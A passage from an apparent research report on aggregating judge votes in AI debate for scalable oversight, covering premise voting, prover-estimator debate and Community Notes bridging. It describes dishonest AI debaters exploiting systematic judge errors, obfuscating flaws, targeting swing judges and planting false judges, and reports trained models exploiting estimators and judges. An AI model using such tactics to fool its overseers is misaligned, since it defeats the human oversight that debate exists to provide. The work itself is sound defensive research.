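| One premise is false | 92% | 99.5% |

Voting on the whole claim is slightly more accurate when the claim is false, but only because it rejects nearly every claim. If each false claim has one false premise, voting on the premises is more accurate overall whenever more than about 12% of claims are true. As the jury theorem predicts, a majority corrects many of the judges' errors on each premise, but a single judge who has to get all three premises right will reject most true claims.

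Bovens and Rabinowicz (2006), in *Democratic Answers to Complex Questions*, reached a similar conclusion. Premise-based voting is always better if the group wants to be right for the right reasons. If only the verdict matters, premise-based voting is usually better, but conclusion-based voting is better in some cases.

This is a strong argument for voting on factual premises. It's weaker when a debater chooses the split, because the debater can choose premises that judges tend to get wrong. If each judge has a 40% chance of spotting that one premise is false, the panel accepts that premise 73% of the time. The argument doesn't apply to whether cleaner air is worth the cost, because that question may have no right answer for the majority to find.

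### Recursive debate before a panel

Recursive debate relies on the opponent finding a part of a bad argument that the judge will reject. This can work with one judge. For example, if judge 1 decides alone, debater B wins by disputing whether the charge would cut traffic. When all three judges vote, B loses whichever premise it disputes, because each judge rejects a different premise and so every premise passes 2 to 1.

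Using a panel still has an advantage. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* identifies systematic human error as a weak point of debate and describes protocols as trees of claims, in which people answer the questions at the ends of the branches. A large tree gives a dishonest debater many questions to steer towards, and the debater may need only one that the judge gets wrong. If a judge is wrong about 1% of small questions, a debater who can choose among 100 of them has a 63% chance of finding at least one that the judge gets wrong.

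According to Carro and colleagues' summary, Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) argue in *Judge Hacking in Recursive Debate Protocols* that systematic errors by judges could let dishonest debaters win, and that a diverse jury may reduce the risk. If nine judges each erred on 1% of questions, independently of one another, a majority would almost never be wrong about the same question.

Voudouris and his co-authors also argue that a jury has to withstand the worst claims a debater can reach, not just perform well on average. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments don't test this, because their debaters argued for fixed statements. A debater who chooses how to split the claim can look for errors the judges share and for splits that spread their objections across different parts.

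### Prover-estimator debate

A dishonest debater can also split a claim so that nobody can find the flaw. Suppose Alice claims that a very large number is prime. She divides the possible factors into ranges and says that no range contains a factor. Bob can quickly test the number and show that it isn't prime, but finding a factor may be practically impossible, so he doesn't know which range to dispute. This is the obfuscated arguments problem, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that it arose naturally in earlier experiments.

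Their solution, prover-estimator debate, changes what Bob has to do:

1. Alice, the prover, states an answer and splits it into subclaims.
2. Bob, the estimator, gives probabilities for the subclaims being true.
3. Alice picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right.
4. They split that subclaim in the same way, and continue until they reach a question for the human judge.

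Alice earns a reward when she correctly says whether one of Bob's probabilities is too high or too low. The protocol checks each probability against those he gives in the next round and, at the end, against the human judgment. If one of ten subclaims is false and neither debater knows which, Bob can give each a 10% chance of being false. Whichever one Alice picks, he will probably be off by only 10 points, so hiding the flaw gains her little.

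Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can hold a dishonest Alice to a low reward without using much more computing power than she does. An honest Alice is sure to do well only if her argument is stable. They call a split ρ-stable if, whenever the answer to each subclaim changes with probability at most ε, the answer to the whole claim changes with probability at most ρε. An earlier draft defined stability differently, which led to an error in the main theorem.

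If two-thirds of studies support a drug, the claim that most studies support it has a ρ of 4, however many studies there are. But for a claim that needs all its premises to be true, ρ equals the number of premises. The three road-charge judges are the worst case for ρ = 3. A judge drawn at random has a one-third chance of rejecting any given premise, but always rejects the charge. An honest Alice is guaranteed an average reward of 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of levels of splitting. With ρ = 3 and five levels, that is 1/729, so training would have to pick up a very small signal.

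The theory also assumes that human judgment gives the correct answers at the bottom of the tree, and it derives the correct answer to the whole claim from them. If the operator uses a majority panel to give those answers, the result is premise-based voting, even if both debaters play perfectly. Bob should expect each road-charge premise to pass, so he should give all three high probabilities, and the charge wins.

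In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tested the protocol on reading-comprehension questions. They trained two copies of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, one as prover and one as estimator, and used larger AI models in place of the human judge. Training consistently failed to produce truthful reasoning, and the models instead settled on strategies that exploited the estimator's weaknesses or conveyed no useful information.

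Guan and Hou argue that the models' small size doesn't fully explain this, and that training may not lead models to the honest strategies that the theory favours. But the models were very small, and the estimator sometimes failed to give a valid probability before training. Guan and Hou also trained the estimator on known answers to the subclaims instead of using the rewards in the theorem. The experiment gives reason for caution about using the protocol in practice, but it doesn't test the theorem's guarantee.

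### Choosing what the panel votes on

If judges can read the whole debate, the operator should ask about the premises and the conclusion on the same ballot. This adds little work and reveals any conflict between the votes. The operator should also announce beforehand which vote decides the debate. On a contested question, this should usually be the vote on the conclusion, because judges can have different good reasons for rejecting it. The votes on the premises then show the losing debater which objections mattered.

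The operator could ask judges to accept the panel's findings only on factual premises before voting on the whole claim. If judge 1 accepts that the charge would cut traffic, she now supports it, but it still loses 2 to 1. If the operator also treats "no cheaper measure" as factual, judge 3 changes her vote, and the charge wins 2 to 1. The operator therefore has to classify the premises before anyone votes, and both debaters should be able to challenge the classification.

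When the whole argument is too large to read, the operator could draw one judge at random, keep her for the entire debate and reveal her identity only at the end. Her answers would at least be consistent with one another. Prover-estimator debate lets Bob report probabilities for combinations of answers, so he could then give each premise a probability of two-thirds and all three together a probability of zero. Repeating the process with nine judges and counting their conclusions would give a panel verdict, but it would take nine debates, and the theorem doesn't cover this use of the protocol.

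A less demanding option is to let B challenge the premises together. The panel would vote on whether all three hold, which judges may be able to do even if they can't check the details behind each one. B should have to choose between this and disputing a single premise, because otherwise it would get two chances to win.

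## Requiring agreement across opposing camps

The aggregation rules considered so far ignore which camp a vote comes from, so the larger camp can win every time. A bridging rule prevents this by requiring support from opposing camps. But someone has to define the camps, and each camp can block the other.

### What counts as bridging

In *Bridging Systems*, Ovadya and Thorburn (2023) call a system "bridging" if it increases mutual understanding and trust across divides. This is hard to measure, so a practical system needs a simpler signal. They see promise in diverse approval, which is approval from people who would normally disagree.

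Diverse approval doesn't require agreement, because a judge can approve of a fair statement of a view she rejects. The questions "Did debater A argue helpfully?" and "Should answer A win?" may therefore get different results, and only the answer to the second is a verdict on the road charge.

Several systems already use agreement across opposing camps. YourView, an Australian website that operated before the 2013 election, gave commenters more credibility if people who disagreed with them on an issue supported their comments. Polis, which Taiwan has used for public consultations, sorts participants into two to five groups by how they vote and highlights statements that have support across the groups. The best-studied example is Community Notes.

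### How Community Notes scores a note

On X, formerly Twitter, volunteers write short notes to correct or explain misleading posts, and other volunteers rate the notes. X says it shows a note to the public if enough contributors from different points of view rate it helpful. Meta uses the same kind of algorithm.

Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe the original version, which they developed at Twitter. An earlier rule had required 84% of a note's ratings to be "helpful". The new algorithm counts "helpful" as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0, and predicts each rating with this formula:

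predicted rating = global mean + rater intercept + note intercept + (rater factor × note factor)

| Term | What it absorbs |
|---|---|
| Global mean | How readily raters in general call notes helpful |
| Rater intercept | How lenient this rater is |
| Rater factor × note factor | Approval or disapproval that comes from the rater's viewpoint |
| Note intercept | Approval that the other terms don't explain |

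The factors are positive or negative numbers that represent viewpoints. The predicted rating goes up if the rater's and the note's factors have the same sign, and down if the signs differ. The algorithm estimates all these numbers together from the ratings, without using data on anyone's politics. It chooses values that make the predictions as accurate as possible while penalising large values.

The algorithm penalizes intercepts five times as heavily as factors (0.15 versus 0.03). If a shared viewpoint can explain a note's support, the algorithm therefore attributes the support mostly to that viewpoint and keeps the note's intercept low. X shows a note if its intercept is at least 0.40. A note at −0.08 or below counts as not helpful, and notes in between need more ratings.

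### Two notes with eight votes each

Suppose a post claims that a $10 road charge will cost every driver $3,650 a year. One note calls this motor-lobby propaganda and says the charge will save lives. Another says the charge applies only on working days, so someone who drives in on all 250 would pay $2,500.

Ten people rate both notes. Eight are in a pro-charge camp and have a factor of 0.5, and two are in an anti-charge camp and have a factor of −0.5. The global mean and each rater's intercept are both 0.17, the averages that *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) used for X. The table shows the results with those values fixed and the penalties above applied.

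| Note | "Helpful" from pro-charge camp | "Helpful" from anti-charge camp | Note factor | Note intercept | Shown? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Propaganda | 8 of 8 | 0 of 2 | 0.88 | 0.17 | No |
| Working days | 6 of 8 | 2 of 2 | −0.11 | 0.43 | Yes |

Both notes got eight "helpful" ratings out of ten. For the propaganda note, the formula predicts a rating of 0.17 + 0.17 + 0.17 + 0.5 × 0.88 = 0.95 from the pro-charge camp and 0.07 from the anti-charge camp. Viewpoint explains nearly all the difference between the camps, so the note intercept stays low. The working-days note lost two votes in the pro-charge camp but got "helpful" ratings from both people in the anti-charge camp, a pattern that viewpoint can't explain.

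Ratings from the smaller camp also matter more. The working-days note's intercept would fall from 0.43 to 0.24 if one anti-charge rater changed her mind about it, but only to 0.37 if one of its pro-charge supporters did. With five raters from each camp, all ratings would count equally, and a note would need about 80% of them to be "helpful", so three of the ten raters could keep it from appearing.

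A survey of Twitter users by Wojcik and colleagues provides some evidence that the algorithm picks better notes than the old rule did. People who saw a note chosen by the old rule were 22% less likely to agree with the misleading post than people who saw no note. For notes chosen by the new kind of algorithm, the reduction was 41%. Republicans found these notes more helpful by about 10 percentage points, and Democrats by about 3.

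However, the team used the same survey to choose among algorithms, which tends to make the chosen one look better than it is. In a later survey, the reduction was 26%, though that survey included some notes that scored too low to be shown publicly.

### Helpful notes that never appear

Researchers can't easily count the algorithm's mistakes on real notes because nobody knows how helpful those notes truly are. Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, therefore simulated the notes and raters. They gave each note a true helpfulness and viewpoint, and each rater a true leniency and viewpoint. They then generated ratings from these values, ran X's published code on the ratings, and checked its decisions against the true values.

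The main simulations had 20,000 notes, 10,750 raters and about 1.84 million ratings, and the pattern of who rated what resembled the real one. All the raters were honest at first, but the algorithm still left more than 40% of the helpful notes unpublished in most conditions. The researchers put the figure at 30–40% for their baseline, where opinion wasn't polarised. When raters varied a lot in leniency, more than 80% of the helpful notes went unpublished. When the notes themselves were highly polarised, nearly 80% of those the algorithm published shouldn't have qualified, because they weren't helpful enough or were too partisan.

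Missing ratings probably cause much of the problem. In a smaller test where every rater rated every note, the algorithm missed only 1.3% of the helpful notes. A debate operator can ask every judge on a panel to vote, but if it infers the judges' camps from their past votes, it will usually have few votes per judge. Even with the baseline errors, the published notes were on average only about 1% less helpful than the notes that should have appeared.

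Truong and colleagues then added bad raters, who deliberately rated helpful notes down. When these raters attacked every helpful note, they needed to make up only about 12% of all raters to ensure that only unhelpful notes appeared. When they attacked only helpful notes with one viewpoint, they needed to make up about 20% to suppress all of them, while notes on the other side appeared as before. With polarised raters, or raters who preferred notes from one side, a share of bad raters between 5% and 19% was enough to suppress nine-tenths of the targeted notes.

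To exclude bad raters, X's algorithm removes raters who disagree too often with the notes' final status. This filter worked while bad raters were rare. Once there were enough of them to change the final status, their ratings agreed with it, so the filter kept them. When the bad raters targeted one side, most of the raters the filter removed were honest.

Real bad raters can't recognise helpful notes perfectly the way the simulated ones could, and 12 per cent of the people who have rated notes on X is more than 130,000 accounts. But these thresholds are for disabling the whole system, and an attacker who cares about one note needs far fewer accounts.

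### False accounts on both sides

Selvam and colleagues estimated how many. Four of the paper's seven authors work on Community Notes at xAI. The other three, including Selvam, are at Stanford University, and Selvam was an intern at xAI. The team therefore knows the system well but has an interest in showing that X has dealt with the problem. They ran their tests on X's public data and did not manipulate any live notes.

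Among notes that scored below the median, up to 10.7% could have crossed the 0.40 threshold with fewer than ten added ratings. This assumes that false accounts can appear to hold any viewpoint found among real users. The figure was 7.0% with the narrower range of viewpoints that the simulated accounts achieved. None of the notes that scored low enough to count as not helpful could be lifted this easily. A few ratings could also push many published notes back below the threshold.

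The algorithm can be exploited because it infers a rater's camp from her past ratings. Someone who controls several accounts can give them opposing rating histories, then have them all support the same note, which the algorithm treats as agreement across a divide. An ordinary Sybil attack only needs accounts that look like different people. Making them look like opponents takes more preparation but not many more accounts.

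Inferring viewpoints also means that a "not helpful" rating can sometimes raise a note's score. In effect, the algorithm arranges raters by viewpoint, draws a line through their ratings, and takes the note's score from the line's height in the centre. Suppose all the ratings so far are favourable and come from moderate left-wing raters. If someone further left then rates the note "not helpful", the line tilts up towards the right, and its height in the centre can increase. In debate training, this could reward a debater for losing a judge's vote. Simply counting votes within each camp avoids the problem.

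The study covers only the core of the algorithm. X also looks for accounts that rate suspiciously alike, checks scores without the most active 0.1% of raters, and requires at least four "helpful" ratings from each side. The four-rating requirement does little against accounts that already appear to be on both sides. A manipulated note may also stop being shown once the public sees it and more people rate it.

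X has since added a stronger defence. It asks a sample of contributors to rate a note and recalculates the score from their ratings alone. If that score differs too much from the usual one, X doesn't show the note. Volunteers can still rate any note they like, but an attacker can no longer be sure that his accounts will be in the sample. Selvam and colleagues estimate that manipulating one note would cost about $30 without this check. If X sampled 1% of raters, the attacker would need a hundred times as many accounts, which would raise the cost to about $3,000.

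X keeps changing the system, so these results may not describe its current version. In November 2025, X announced a pilot of a new way to combine ratings, according to a public comment published by the Oversight Board (2025), which reviews Meta's moderation decisions.

### What a debater would aim for

A debate operator could use a much simpler bridging rule than X's. Suppose the operator draws five judges from each camp and requires an answer to get at least three votes in both. Each pro-charge judge has a 0.9 chance of voting for the charge, and each anti-charge judge has a 0.3 chance. Debater A, who defends the charge, is almost certain to win enough votes in the pro-charge camp but has only a 16% chance of doing so in the anti-charge camp, so its overall chance of winning is also about 16%.

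Under this rule, an argument that multiplies one judge's odds of voting for A by 1.5 raises A's chance of winning by 2.4 percentage points if it works on an anti-charge judge, but by only 0.02 points if it works on a pro-charge judge. A's best target is the least convinced camp, whereas under majority rule it was usually the median judge of the whole panel. If the judges in the least convinced camp differ, the most valuable one is usually near the middle of that camp.

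Bridging is attractive for debate mainly because A has to answer the objections of people who dislike its answer, which a one-sided debate often leaves out. But A can still use manipulation to win those judges over. It can also win without two of the five pro-charge judges, so it may neglect its own side's concerns to please the other side.

### Why blocking is easier than winning

Debater B needs three votes from the pro-charge camp to win. Each judge there has only a 0.1 chance of voting for B, so B wins less than 1% of the time. But 83% of debates end without a verdict, and if the city leaves its roads free in those cases, B gets what it wants in nearly 84% of debates.

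A needs three votes in each camp to win, but B can stop A with three votes in either one. B therefore has little reason to persuade the pro-charge camp and does better by keeping the anti-charge camp hostile, for instance by reminding those judges which politicians support the charge. People who want to block an answer can also do so by serving as judges. If honest anti-charge judges each had a 0.6 chance of supporting A, A would win 68% of the time. If one in five of that camp always voted against A, A would win only 46% of the time.

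The effect of a block depends on what happens when there is no verdict. If the operator falls back on a majority vote, the larger camp has no need to compromise. If the operator holds another debate, B can block that verdict too, though new arguments might help. Leaving things as they are makes sense when a wrong change would be much worse than a delay, but it gives a large advantage to whoever defends the status quo.

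The operator can at least avoid training debaters to block by using the bridging rule only for the verdict and rewarding debaters by vote share. A vote that completes a block then gives a debater no more reward than any other vote, but A loses its special incentive to persuade the hostile camp. If the operator instead treats every debate without a verdict as a draw, A keeps some of that incentive, but B still gets half the reward for a block and will rarely have a realistic chance of more.

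Blocking may also be hard to distinguish from honest disagreement. In the X data that Selvam and colleagues used, 88.1% of notes were still waiting for more ratings and only 7.9% had "helpful" status. Many of the rest had probably attracted too little attention or didn't deserve to appear. But an operator who saw 88% of debates end without a verdict would need to find out whether blocking was the cause.

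### Answers that nobody minds

If debaters write their own answers, they can also try to satisfy both camps by saying very little. Ovadya and Thorburn warn that rewarding diverse approval may favor shallow content such as cat memes, and they ask what "bridging-bait" would look like. In the road-charge debate, it might be "the city should take a balanced approach to traffic", which both camps could support but which doesn't settle whether the city should charge drivers.

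The operator can reduce this problem by requiring each answer to name the charge, the hours and the starting date, and by rejecting answers that postpone the decision. But it shouldn't reject every compromise, because a rush-hour charge with exemptions for night workers may be the best answer available, and a debater might never have had a reason to propose it under majority rule.

Two camps can also agree on something that harms people outside both. Ovadya and Thorburn give the example of a prejudice against a disadvantaged minority that some people on the left and right share. Similarly, drivers and non-drivers in the city might all support a charge that applies only to delivery workers from neighbouring towns. If no delivery workers are on the panel, a bridging rule will count this as broad agreement. The operator needs separate limits on what an answer may do to people outside the camps.

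### Who defines the camps

An operator who infers camps from past votes will find whatever division best explains those votes. X represents each person's viewpoint with one number, which Selvam and colleagues say usually corresponds to political orientation. But on the road charge, the important division may be between people who live in the centre and people who live far out. If the algorithm has sorted judges by party, central residents from both parties could together pass the charge, and the operator would report agreement between opposing camps even though party hardly mattered on this question.

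Allowing more than one dimension might help, although Wojcik and colleagues found that a second dimension barely improved predictions on their early data. The algorithm could also then bridge differences in taste, such as whether people like humour in a note. Ovadya and Thorburn say it is an open problem how to tell deep political divides from harmless ones, such as the one between librarians and people who like fishing.

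The operator could define the camps itself, but this gives it a kind of agenda control, because both the boundaries and the number of camps affect the result. If A has an 80% chance of carrying each camp independently, it wins 64% of the time with two camps, 51% with three and 33% with five. Someone who wants to stop the road charge could therefore ask for separate representation for motorcyclists, shopkeepers and commuters, and each request might sound fair.

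Some groups arguably shouldn't have a veto. Ovadya and Thorburn note that many people would object to bridging a divide with a group that doesn't respect human rights. People also disagree about which groups those are, and the operator can't settle that with a bridging rule, because the rule works only once the camps have been identified.

### Defending a bridging panel

As in any open pool, the strongest defence is to assign judges at random instead of letting them choose their debates. The operator should draw separately from each camp, and judges should hear debates on all kinds of answers. In Truong and colleagues' simulations, honest raters made fewer errors when they rated notes from the opposing side, but coordinated bad raters could more easily break the system when raters preferred to rate notes from one side, whether their own or the other. The system was hardest to break when unpolarised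 raters chose notes without regard to viewpoint.

Assigning judges to debates doesn't stop them from pretending to belong to another camp. If the operator asks judges which camp they're in, a supporter of the charge can claim to oppose it and then act persuaded. Her vote would count for much more in the opposing camp than in her own. Inferring camps from votes in assigned debates makes this slower, since she would have to vote against her own side for some time, but a patient attacker could still do it.

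Verified membership is harder to fake. The operator could use home addresses to separate central from suburban judges, or vehicle records to separate drivers from non-drivers, and finalize the lists before anyone registers the question. This works only where an official record matches the division that matters. A car owner may strongly support the charge, and no official record shows how people weigh cleaner air against its cost. Verification also doesn't prevent bribery, which is more attractive under a bridging rule because a few votes in one camp can block an answer.

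The operator can also watch for coordinated blocking. Truong and colleagues found that when bad raters targeted one side, the share of that side's notes that appeared fell from about 20% to about 1%. A similar fall in one camp's success rate would justify an investigation, although the camp's recent answers might just have been unpopular. Truong and colleagues also point out that detecting the fall requires an independent way to tell which side a note belongs to, because the algorithm's own estimates of viewpoint become less accurate during an attack.

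The safest version of bridging for a debate panel is simple. The operator verifies each judge's camp, assigns judges at random, gives each judge one vote and publishes a separate count for each camp. If there is no reliable record of the camps, the operator would do better to decide by majority and publish the inferred camp counts beside the verdict. Readers can then see when an answer won with support from only one camp, and nobody can block it by posing as a member of the other.

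## Comparing single-judge, majority and bridging designs on one pool

Running each tactic on the same nine road-charge judges shows how much the design matters. Their chances of voting for the charge, answer A, are 0.90, 0.85, 0.80 and 0.75 in camp X, 0.50 for the centre judge, and 0.25, 0.20, 0.15 and 0.10 in camp Y. The operator can let one judge decide, require five of the nine votes, or use a bridging rule. The bridging rule here ignores the centre judge and requires an answer to win at least three of the four votes in each camp. Votes are independent unless stated otherwise.

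In an ordinary debate, A has a 50% chance of winning with either one randomly drawn judge or a majority. Under the bridging rule, camp X gives A all four votes with probability 0.90 × 0.85 × 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.459 and exactly three with probability 0.400, so A carries that camp 85.9% of the time. A carries camp Y only 1.7% of the time, and therefore carries both camps in about 1.5% of debates (0.859 × 0.017). B's chance is the same, so about 97% of debates end without a verdict.

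### Moving the centre judge

Suppose A finds an argument that raises the centre judge's chance of voting for A from 0.50 to 0.80. Under majority rule, the other eight judges give A at least five votes with probability 0.307 and split 4 to 4 with probability 0.386. The argument therefore raises A's chance of winning from 0.307 + 0.50 × 0.386 = 0.50 to 0.307 + 0.80 × 0.386 = 0.62.

If the operator draws one judge after the debate, A's chance of winning rises only from 4.5/9 (0.50) to 4.8/9 (0.53). If the centre judge is the only judge and A knows this in advance, it rises to 0.80. If A could multiply any announced judge's odds by four, as the argument did with the centre judge's, A would win 71% of the time on average. Hiding the judge's identity until the end therefore lowers A's average chance by 18 percentage points, if A can write a transcript for only one judge at a time.

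The argument doesn't improve A's chance under the bridging rule, because the centre judge's vote doesn't count. A would do better to target camp Y, where raising the judge at 0.10 by the same 30 points would lift A's chance from 1.5% to 3.9%.

### Adding false judges

If two false supporters of A join the panel, a majority is six votes out of eleven. A then needs at least four of the nine honest votes and gets them 81% of the time. With one judge drawn from the eleven, A's chance of winning is 6.5/11, or 59%.

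Under the bridging rule, adding two false supporters to camp Y doesn't help A. The camp then has six members, and three-quarters of six rounds up to five, so A still needs three honest votes. A third doesn't help either. With four, A needs six of eight votes, and only two have to be honest, which raises its chance to 0.859 × 0.141, or about 12%. A needs twelve false supporters to carry camp Y without any honest votes.

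Blocking is much easier. If two people who always refuse A join camp X, A needs five votes there but has at most four possible supporters, so it can't win. *Safe Voting* (2020) gives a similar example with three honest voters, two false ones and a rule that keeps the status quo unless more than 90% vote for change. The false voters can't force a change, but they can block one unless at least 19 honest voters support it. *Reality-Aware Social Choice* (2017) calls protection against forced changes "sybil safety" and the ability to make changes despite false voters "sybil liveness". The bridging rule provides strong sybil safety but very little sybil liveness.

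The bridging design's safety also depends on letting the camps grow. If camp Y has only four seats and false supporters replace the judges at 0.15 and 0.10, A needs just one vote from the remaining two judges, which gives it a 34% chance. Under majority rule, the same two replacements would give A a 95% chance.

### The other tactics

The table gives A's chance of winning under each tactic, with the single judge drawn after the debate.

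| Tactic | One judge | Majority | Bridging |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.015 |
| Moving the centre judge to 0.80 | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.015 |
| Adding two false supporters (in camp Y) | 0.59 | 0.81 | 0.015 |
| Adding a copy of answer B | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.015 |
| Striking two judges while B strikes none | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.043 |
| Splitting the claim into two premises | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.033 |
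| Running up to five debates and reporting only a win | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.07 |

The copy of B works under majority voting because B's supporters split randomly between two answers and the answer with the most votes wins, with ties broken at random. A strikes the judges at 0.15 and 0.10. That leaves two judges in camp Y, and A needs both.

When the claim is split into two premises, each judge accepts or rejects them independently of each other, and her probability of accepting both equals her original probability of accepting the claim. The centre judge, for example, accepts each premise 71% of the time. A majority accepts each premise 89% of the time, so both pass 80% of the time. A single judge who rules on both premises accepts the claim as often as before.

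Extreme reports matter only if the operator collects probabilities. If the judge at 0.90 reports 0.999 and the other judges report honestly, the average rises from 0.50 to 0.51 and the geometric mean of odds rises to 0.63, while the median doesn't move.

Majority rule does worst in most rows. The hidden single judge looks surprisingly good, but its verdict depends so heavily on which judge is drawn that even honest arguments can hardly influence it. An honest argument that deserved to persuade the centre judge would also raise A's chance by only three points.

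### When centre members join a camp

A rule that ignores the centre gives people there a reason to join a camp. This happened in Northern Ireland's Assembly in November 2001, when David Trimble and Mark Durkan stood for First Minister and Deputy First Minister. They needed a majority of unionist members and a majority of nationalist members. Alliance Party's *Face Up to Democratic Change* says that over 70% of the Assembly supported them in the first vote, but most unionists did not. According to The Irish Times' *Alliance considers new move to rescue Trimble*, Trimble fell one vote short after dissent within his own party.

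The official record of the Northern Ireland Assembly (2001) shows that on 6 November members first voted to let anyone change camp with immediate effect, a motion that 28 of the 57 unionists supported. Three centre members of the Alliance Party then registered as unionists. In the election that followed, 31 of 60 unionists voted yes, and Trimble and Durkan won. The total was 70 to 29 in both votes, so the result depended on those three members changing their registration. The Assembly had rejected, by the same margin, opponents' proposal that a camp's existing members should have to approve newcomers.

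The Alliance Party thought the original rule let a minority hijack the process, and many people would agree. But the safeguard failed once people could get round it by changing their registration, which is a good reason to close the camp lists early.

The effect of such a move on the nine-judge panel would depend on the threshold. In a camp of four, "three-quarters" and "more than half" both require three votes. If the centre judge joins camp Y, the camp has five judges, so three-quarters requires four votes while more than half still requires three. If her chance of voting for A stays at 0.50, A's chance of winning falls to 0.8% under the three-quarters rule but rises to 6.8% if each camp needs only more than half.

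### If the judges react alike

Real judges read the same speeches, and Kohli found that AI judges share many of their errors. The shared-reaction model draws one random number between 0 and 1 for each debate, and every judge whose chance of voting for A is above that number votes for A. Each judge still votes for A as often as before, but the judge at 0.25 now does so only when the judge at 0.50 does too. The table compares independent votes, the shared-reaction model, and a mixture in which each method is used in half of debates.

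| Design and tactic | Independent | Half shared | Fully shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge, centre judge moved | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| One judge, two false supporters | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Majority, centre judge moved | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| Majority, two false supporters | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Bridging, no tactic | 0.015 | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| Bridging, four false supporters in camp Y | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
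| Bridging, two refusers in camp X | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Majority rule remains more exposed to both tactics than a hidden single judge, and two refusers still block the bridging rule. But under majority rule, false judges are no longer more effective than targeting. The bridging rule also becomes more useful because it reaches a verdict in 30% of fully shared debates, up from 3%.

### Where each design is exposed

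The next table rates the designs more generally. T marks ratings based on theory or arithmetic, S marks those based on simulations or experiments, and F marks those with field evidence from courts, votes or elections. None of the field evidence comes from AI debates.

| Tactic | Single judge | Majority | Bridging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeting | High if debaters know who she is, because only her vote counts; otherwise low (S) | Medium: the centre judge decides if the others split evenly (T) | Low in the centre; debaters turn to the hostile camp (T) |
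| Option control | Low for copies, because she still prefers the same answer; wording can sway her (S) | High: copies split votes, and the order of votes can pick the winner (F) | Low for copies, because A still needs both camps; vague answers may pass (T) |
| Judge shopping | High: one friendly judge is enough (F) | Medium, because several seats matter; high if the sponsor can hide losses (T) | Low for winning, because both camps must agree; higher for blocking (T) |
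| Strikes | Medium: they change the average leaning of the judges left (T) | High if one side is better at striking, because small leanings add up (F) | Low if each camp refills its own seats; otherwise one or two people may hold a veto (T) |
| False judges | Low: their influence equals their share of the pool (T) | High: each adds a full vote (S) | High for blocking, because a few refusals are enough (S); real voters have also changed camp to win (F) |
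| Extreme reports | None: her vote decides however sure she is (T) | None if the operator counts votes; high if it averages log odds (T) | None if each camp counts votes (T) |
| Splitting the claim | Low if she rules on every part, because her answers fit together (T) | High: people with different objections lose on each premise (T) | Medium: each premise passes more easily than the whole claim (T) |

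The simulations behind the bridging entry for false judges include those of Truong and colleagues .

### Checking verdicts with fresh panels

With any of these designs, the operator can check verdicts by having fresh panels judge the same debates, but some disagreement is normal. NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, has twice sent a sample of papers to two separate committees. In 2014 the committees disagreed on 43 of 166 papers (25.9%), and *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023) reports 23.0% disagreement for 2021.

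Those rates overstate how consistent the committees were, because both rejected most papers. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021) notes that the 2014 committees agreed on only about half of the papers they accepted, compared with about 23.5% if they had chosen at random. If the 2021 conference had accepted only the papers picked for talks, its committees would have chosen 29 and 25 of the duplicated papers and agreed on three. An operator should therefore measure how often two honest fresh panels disagree before treating disagreement with the original panel as suspicious.

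For an 80% chance of detecting a gap between two vote shares, p₁ and p₂, at the 5% significance level, each group needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

independent votes. If the original judges give A 55% and the fresh judges give it 45%, n is 7.84 × 0.495 / 0.01, or about 390. That is 44 panels of nine on each side. If the judges are AI models and nine of them are worth only 2.18 independent votes, as on Kohli's main dataset, it is about 178 panels.

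Many existing experiments are too small for this comparison. Liu and colleagues planned for only 80 judges to see each rhetorical device, with another 80 reading unaltered debates. They estimated the effect of anchoring at 9.2 points, with a 95% interval from −2.4 to 20.4. *A superpersuasive autonomous policy debating system* (2025) reports that an AI system won 17 of 20 simulated debates. Three AI judges then read the same transcripts. With only 20 debates, the original 85% win rate has a 95% interval of about 64% to 95%.

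A check designed to detect a ten-point change in vote share would also miss the targeting of one judge. Raising the centre judge's probability of voting for A to 0.80 adds an average of 0.3 votes out of nine, or 3.3 points, to A's vote share, but raises A's chance of a majority by 12 points. Detecting that change in the vote count takes about 233 debates before the shift and 233 after.

Fresh panels also fail to reveal biases that judges share and any fault in the list of answers. In *Pretraining on the Test Set Is No Longer All You Need* (2025), six of seven AI judges ranked the same four debaters identically, which could mean they were all right or all favored the same style. Voudouris (2026), in *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, warns that combining votes can amplify a bias that jurors share.

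### Watching verdict margins during training

The operator can also track how large the winning margins are as training goes on. Close verdicts deserve less trust than the size of the panel suggests. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) shows that if judges are independent and each is right with probability p, a majority that wins by d votes is right with probability

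1 / {1 + [(1 − p)/p]ᵈ}.

If each judge is right with probability p = 0.7, fourteen judges are right 93.8% of the time overall but only 84.5% of the time when they split 8 to 6. Nine judges who split 5 to 4 are right 70% of the time, the same as one judge alone. This formula assumes a right answer exists, but a 5 to 4 verdict on a contested question is also fragile, because targeting a single judge could have reversed it.

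Growing margins aren't necessarily good either, because the debaters may be getting better at exploiting the judges, as Kenton and colleagues' model did without an opponent. Reading the transcripts may not reveal this, because the answers that fooled the AI judges in Wang's experiments were ordinary wrong solutions with no strange text. The operator can check for it by mixing in factual debates with known answers. If margins grow while accuracy on those debates falls, the debaters are probably exploiting the judges. This check won't detect a trick that works only on questions of value.

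Average margins can also stay flat while a debater learns to win more often. *More, better or different?* (2024) describes a theorem by Hoeffding about juries with the same average competence. Three judges who each have a 0.7 chance of voting for a debater give it a majority 78% of the time. If their chances are 1, 1 and 0.1, the average is still 0.7, but the debater always wins. An operator should therefore track both wins and vote shares. The debater should be tested against an opponent that has stopped training, because a model that plays both sides wins half its debates however manipulative it becomes.

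### Comparing win rates by judge

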